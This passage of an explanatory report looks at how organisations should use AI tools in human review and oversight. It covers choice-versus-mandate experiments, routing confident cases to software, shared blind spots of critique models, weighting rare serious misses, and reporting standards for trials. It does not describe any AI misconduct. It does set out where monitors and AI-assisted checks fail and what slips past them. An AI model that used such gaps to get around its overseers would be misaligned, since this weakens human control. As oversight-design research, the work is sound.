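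Ida and colleagues measured each household's contribution as the social value of the electricity it saved, minus about 291 yen for running the scheme. A household could therefore be happy with its rebate and still reduce the scheme's net benefit, if the electricity it saved was worth less to society than that 291 yen.

| Policy | Gain per household (yen) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol everyone | 120.7 | 98.8 |
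| Let everyone choose | 180.6 | 112.1 |
| Enrol or exclude, by characteristics | 186.4 | 66.9 |
| Enrol, exclude or let choose, by characteristics | 477.0 | 87.2 |

With 37.2% take-up, the first two rows imply an average gain of about 486 yen for households that would join and a loss of about 95 yen for those that would decline. That favours free choice over compulsory enrolment, but the difference between the two policies could easily be due to chance.

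The most successful rule used five characteristics, including income, the number of people at home on weekdays and how strongly a household's electricity use peaked in the afternoon. It enrolled 31% of households, excluded 24% and let 45% choose. Ida and colleagues then estimated the scheme's effect within each group.

| Assignment under the rule | Effect on those who would join (yen) | Effect on those who would decline (yen) |
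|---|---|---|
| Choose | +2,203 | −742 |
| Enrolled | −187 | +600 |
| Excluded | −738 | −69 |

Households in the "choose" group make good decisions about whether to enroll. In the "enrolled" group, the households that would decline contribute the most, so giving them a choice would lose their savings. The intervals for −187, −738 and −69 all include zero, so the evidence for excluding anyone is weak.

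Using the same data to find the best rule and to measure its benefit makes the rule look better than it is, a problem known as the winner's curse. In simulations, the uncorrected method overstated this rule's advantage over enrolling everyone by 573 yen, more than the 356-yen advantage that Ida and colleagues report after correction. Their correction, which tests the rule on artificial data built from the real households, nearly eliminated the bias in the simulations. A trial that assigned new households by the rule would still be stronger evidence.

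An organization with 60 reviewers has far too little data for a rule this detailed. It could instead pick one or two characteristics in advance, such as experience, and estimate the ATT and ATU separately for novices and veterans, though even those estimates would be rough.

### Sorting cases instead of people

An organization can also vary the policy from case to case, and some cases may not need a person at all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with an online fact-checking task. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

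In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability, x. This gave the researchers V(x), the share of correct answers people gave at each value of x. Simply following the AI gives a correct answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so software should decide the case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide it otherwise. People did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. They did better in between. At x = 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

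The researchers then tried five arrangements on 2,000 other people.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the AI | 74.7% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

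The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Showing its probabilities to people raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points but left them slightly below the AI. Once software handled the confident cases, showing people the AI's probability for the others made no detectable difference. A trial comparing only people with and without AI would have supported giving everyone the tool, but would not have tested the better option of having software handle the confident cases and people handle the rest.

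People made less effort when they could see the AI's probability. They used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this made almost no difference overall to the quality of the information people gathered for themselves. But for the few statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points (standard error 1.3).

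For an overseer, the equivalent is checking less carefully on their own after a tool has raised an alarm. Relaxing when the tool reports no problem would be more dangerous. Participants did cut their effort most on statements that the AI rated probably true, but the accuracy of their own information barely fell. This is mildly reassuring, though a few dozen short tasks can't show what happens after months of using a tool that is usually right when it reports no problem.

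Organizations can divide the work further by asking a person to judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had an AI score all of them. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects to the AI's scores made them predict a paper's average review score nearly as well as adding all ten. The best aspects to send to people are those where human judgements affect the review score and vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict. A large gap between AI and human scores isn't enough reason to ask a person, because software can correct an AI that always scores one point too high. However, the human judgements came from an AI's reading of existing reviews, and nobody tested the method on reviewers who judged only three aspects.

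### Who should decide?

The main argument for letting overseers choose is that they know things the organization doesn't. In the Japanese experiment, adding free choice to the best rule based on household characteristics raised the gain by 291 yen per household, presumably because households knew things about their own habits that weren't in the records. A reviewer may likewise know that a tool handles one programming language badly. Choice also avoids the resentment and token compliance that a requirement can cause.

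This argument has limits. Ida and colleagues quote the economist Charles Manski's warning against "broad assertions that individuals are better informed than planners", though he adds that doubting such claims doesn't make planning better. Even overseers who know a great deal about what suits them may know little about which errors they miss. Experiments provide only limited evidence that people choose AI where it improves their accuracy.

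Overconfidence is one reason to assign a tool. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that using the available information perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. By their estimate, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have produced 1.7 points of that gain, and correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine information, and an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern.

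But requiring a tool doesn't prevent overconfidence. Participants saw the AI's probability and still gave it too little weight. Automation avoids the problem by taking the decision away from people, which is much riskier in oversight than in fact-checking. The researchers could calibrate their AI because they had thousands of statements with known answers. An organization overseeing a new model doesn't know how that model will fail, and a checker trained similarly may be confidently wrong about the same things. Automatically sending flagged work to a person is safer than automatically approving the rest.

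Shared blind spots can also make individual choice a poor guide when several people check the same work. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors alone and 75% with a critique model, but everyone who relies on the model misses the same 15% of errors. Two reviewers check each piece of work, and their other misses are independent.

| Pair of reviewers | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| Both without the tool | 9% |
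| Both with the tool | 16.2% |
| One with, one without | 7.5% |

Each reviewer in a pair does better with the tool, so each has a good reason to choose it. But if both use it, more errors get through than if neither does. The best policy is to assign the tool to one member of each pair, which trials of individual reviewers would not reveal.

An organization also has reason to require a tool when errors harm other people rather than the reviewers, because reviewers may then reasonably decline a tool that is worth the extra time overall. It could instead pay reviewers for that time and let them choose, which would still make use of what they know.

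### When rare misses matter most

The comparisons so far treat every error as equally bad, which is rarely right for oversight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs from an AI system contain a serious flaw.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws missed | 3 | 4 |
| Sound outputs wrongly blocked | 50 | 10 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 94.7% | 98.6% |

The tool raises accuracy by 3.9 points but lets one additional serious flaw through. If missing a flaw is more than 40 times as bad as blocking a sound output, the organization is better off without the tool. The ATT and ATU can also change sign depending on how the two errors are weighted, so evaluators should calculate them separately for misses and false alarms.

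The weight also determines what software may approve without a person. If x is the probability that an output is flawed and a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, approving does less expected harm than blocking only when

x < 1 / (1 + L)

The limit is 50% with equal weights and about 2.4% with L = 40. In the second case, the tool's probabilities have to be reliable near 2.4%, where there are few flaws to check them against.

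Rare misses are also hard to study. Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 350 flawed outputs in each arm. If 1% of outputs are flawed, that means 35,000 ordinary cases per arm, so researchers will usually have to plant errors. They should plant the serious kinds the organization worries about, since a tool that finds many small bugs may not help overseers catch those.

### How long an estimate lasts

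A better model can change which policy is best, even if the people stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues combined their measurements of human accuracy with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which had web access.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
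| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases for people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, Sol, letting people decide every case would lower accuracy by 3.4 points compared with the AI alone, and even the best division of cases would barely improve on the AI alone. This prediction assumes that people respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, but they might trust a better model more. Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 disagreements the researchers checked.

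One of the experimenters interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies don't separate how well people use an AI now from how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial of new users measures only the first. Researchers can keep a fixed version of the model so that later studies can repeat the comparison, but they can't stop users from changing in the meantime.

Long use can make a tool look better by making people worse without it. Suppose a company requires the tool for a year, and reviewers' unaided catch rate falls from 67% to 62% through lack of practice. Reviewers with the tool still catch 75.5%, so a new trial would find an ATE of 13.5 points instead of 8.5, but the company would only have become more dependent on the tool.

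An organization can watch for such changes by permanently randomizing tool use on a small share of its cases and letting reviewers choose as usual on the rest. If it plants 8,000 errors a year and assigns 5% of them to review with the tool and 5% to review without it, it can estimate the ATE each year to within about 6 points. It should revise its policy when the results change. *Dynamic Targeting*, by Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, shows that revising who gets a treatment over time can beat a fixed assignment, partly because people learn and form habits.

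### What a study should report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for experiments on AI assistance. Researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period studied. They should log actual use of the tool and decide beforehand what counts as use. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

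The guidelines treat people who don't use an assigned tool mainly as a threat to the experiment. When an organization is considering an optional tool, the people who decline it are part of what the study needs to measure. A study that others can use for that decision should report:

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Average result, spread and number of people in every arm | Calculating the ATE, ATT and ATU, and noticing a fall in unaided skill |
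| Take-up in every arm, including forbidden use | Converting effects of an offer into effects of use |
| Who declined, how they performed and their reasons | Judging whether other overseers would choose in the same way |
| What people used when they didn't have the tool | Judging whether the gain would be similar elsewhere |
| Misses and false alarms, separately | Applying a different weight to serious errors |
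| People and cases that never entered the study | Estimating how far the result could be off |
| Version of the model, instructions and dates | Deciding whether the result is still current |

The "no tool" condition also needs a description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, notes that people in a control group may get AI-written answers from an ordinary search engine or use a chatbot after hours.
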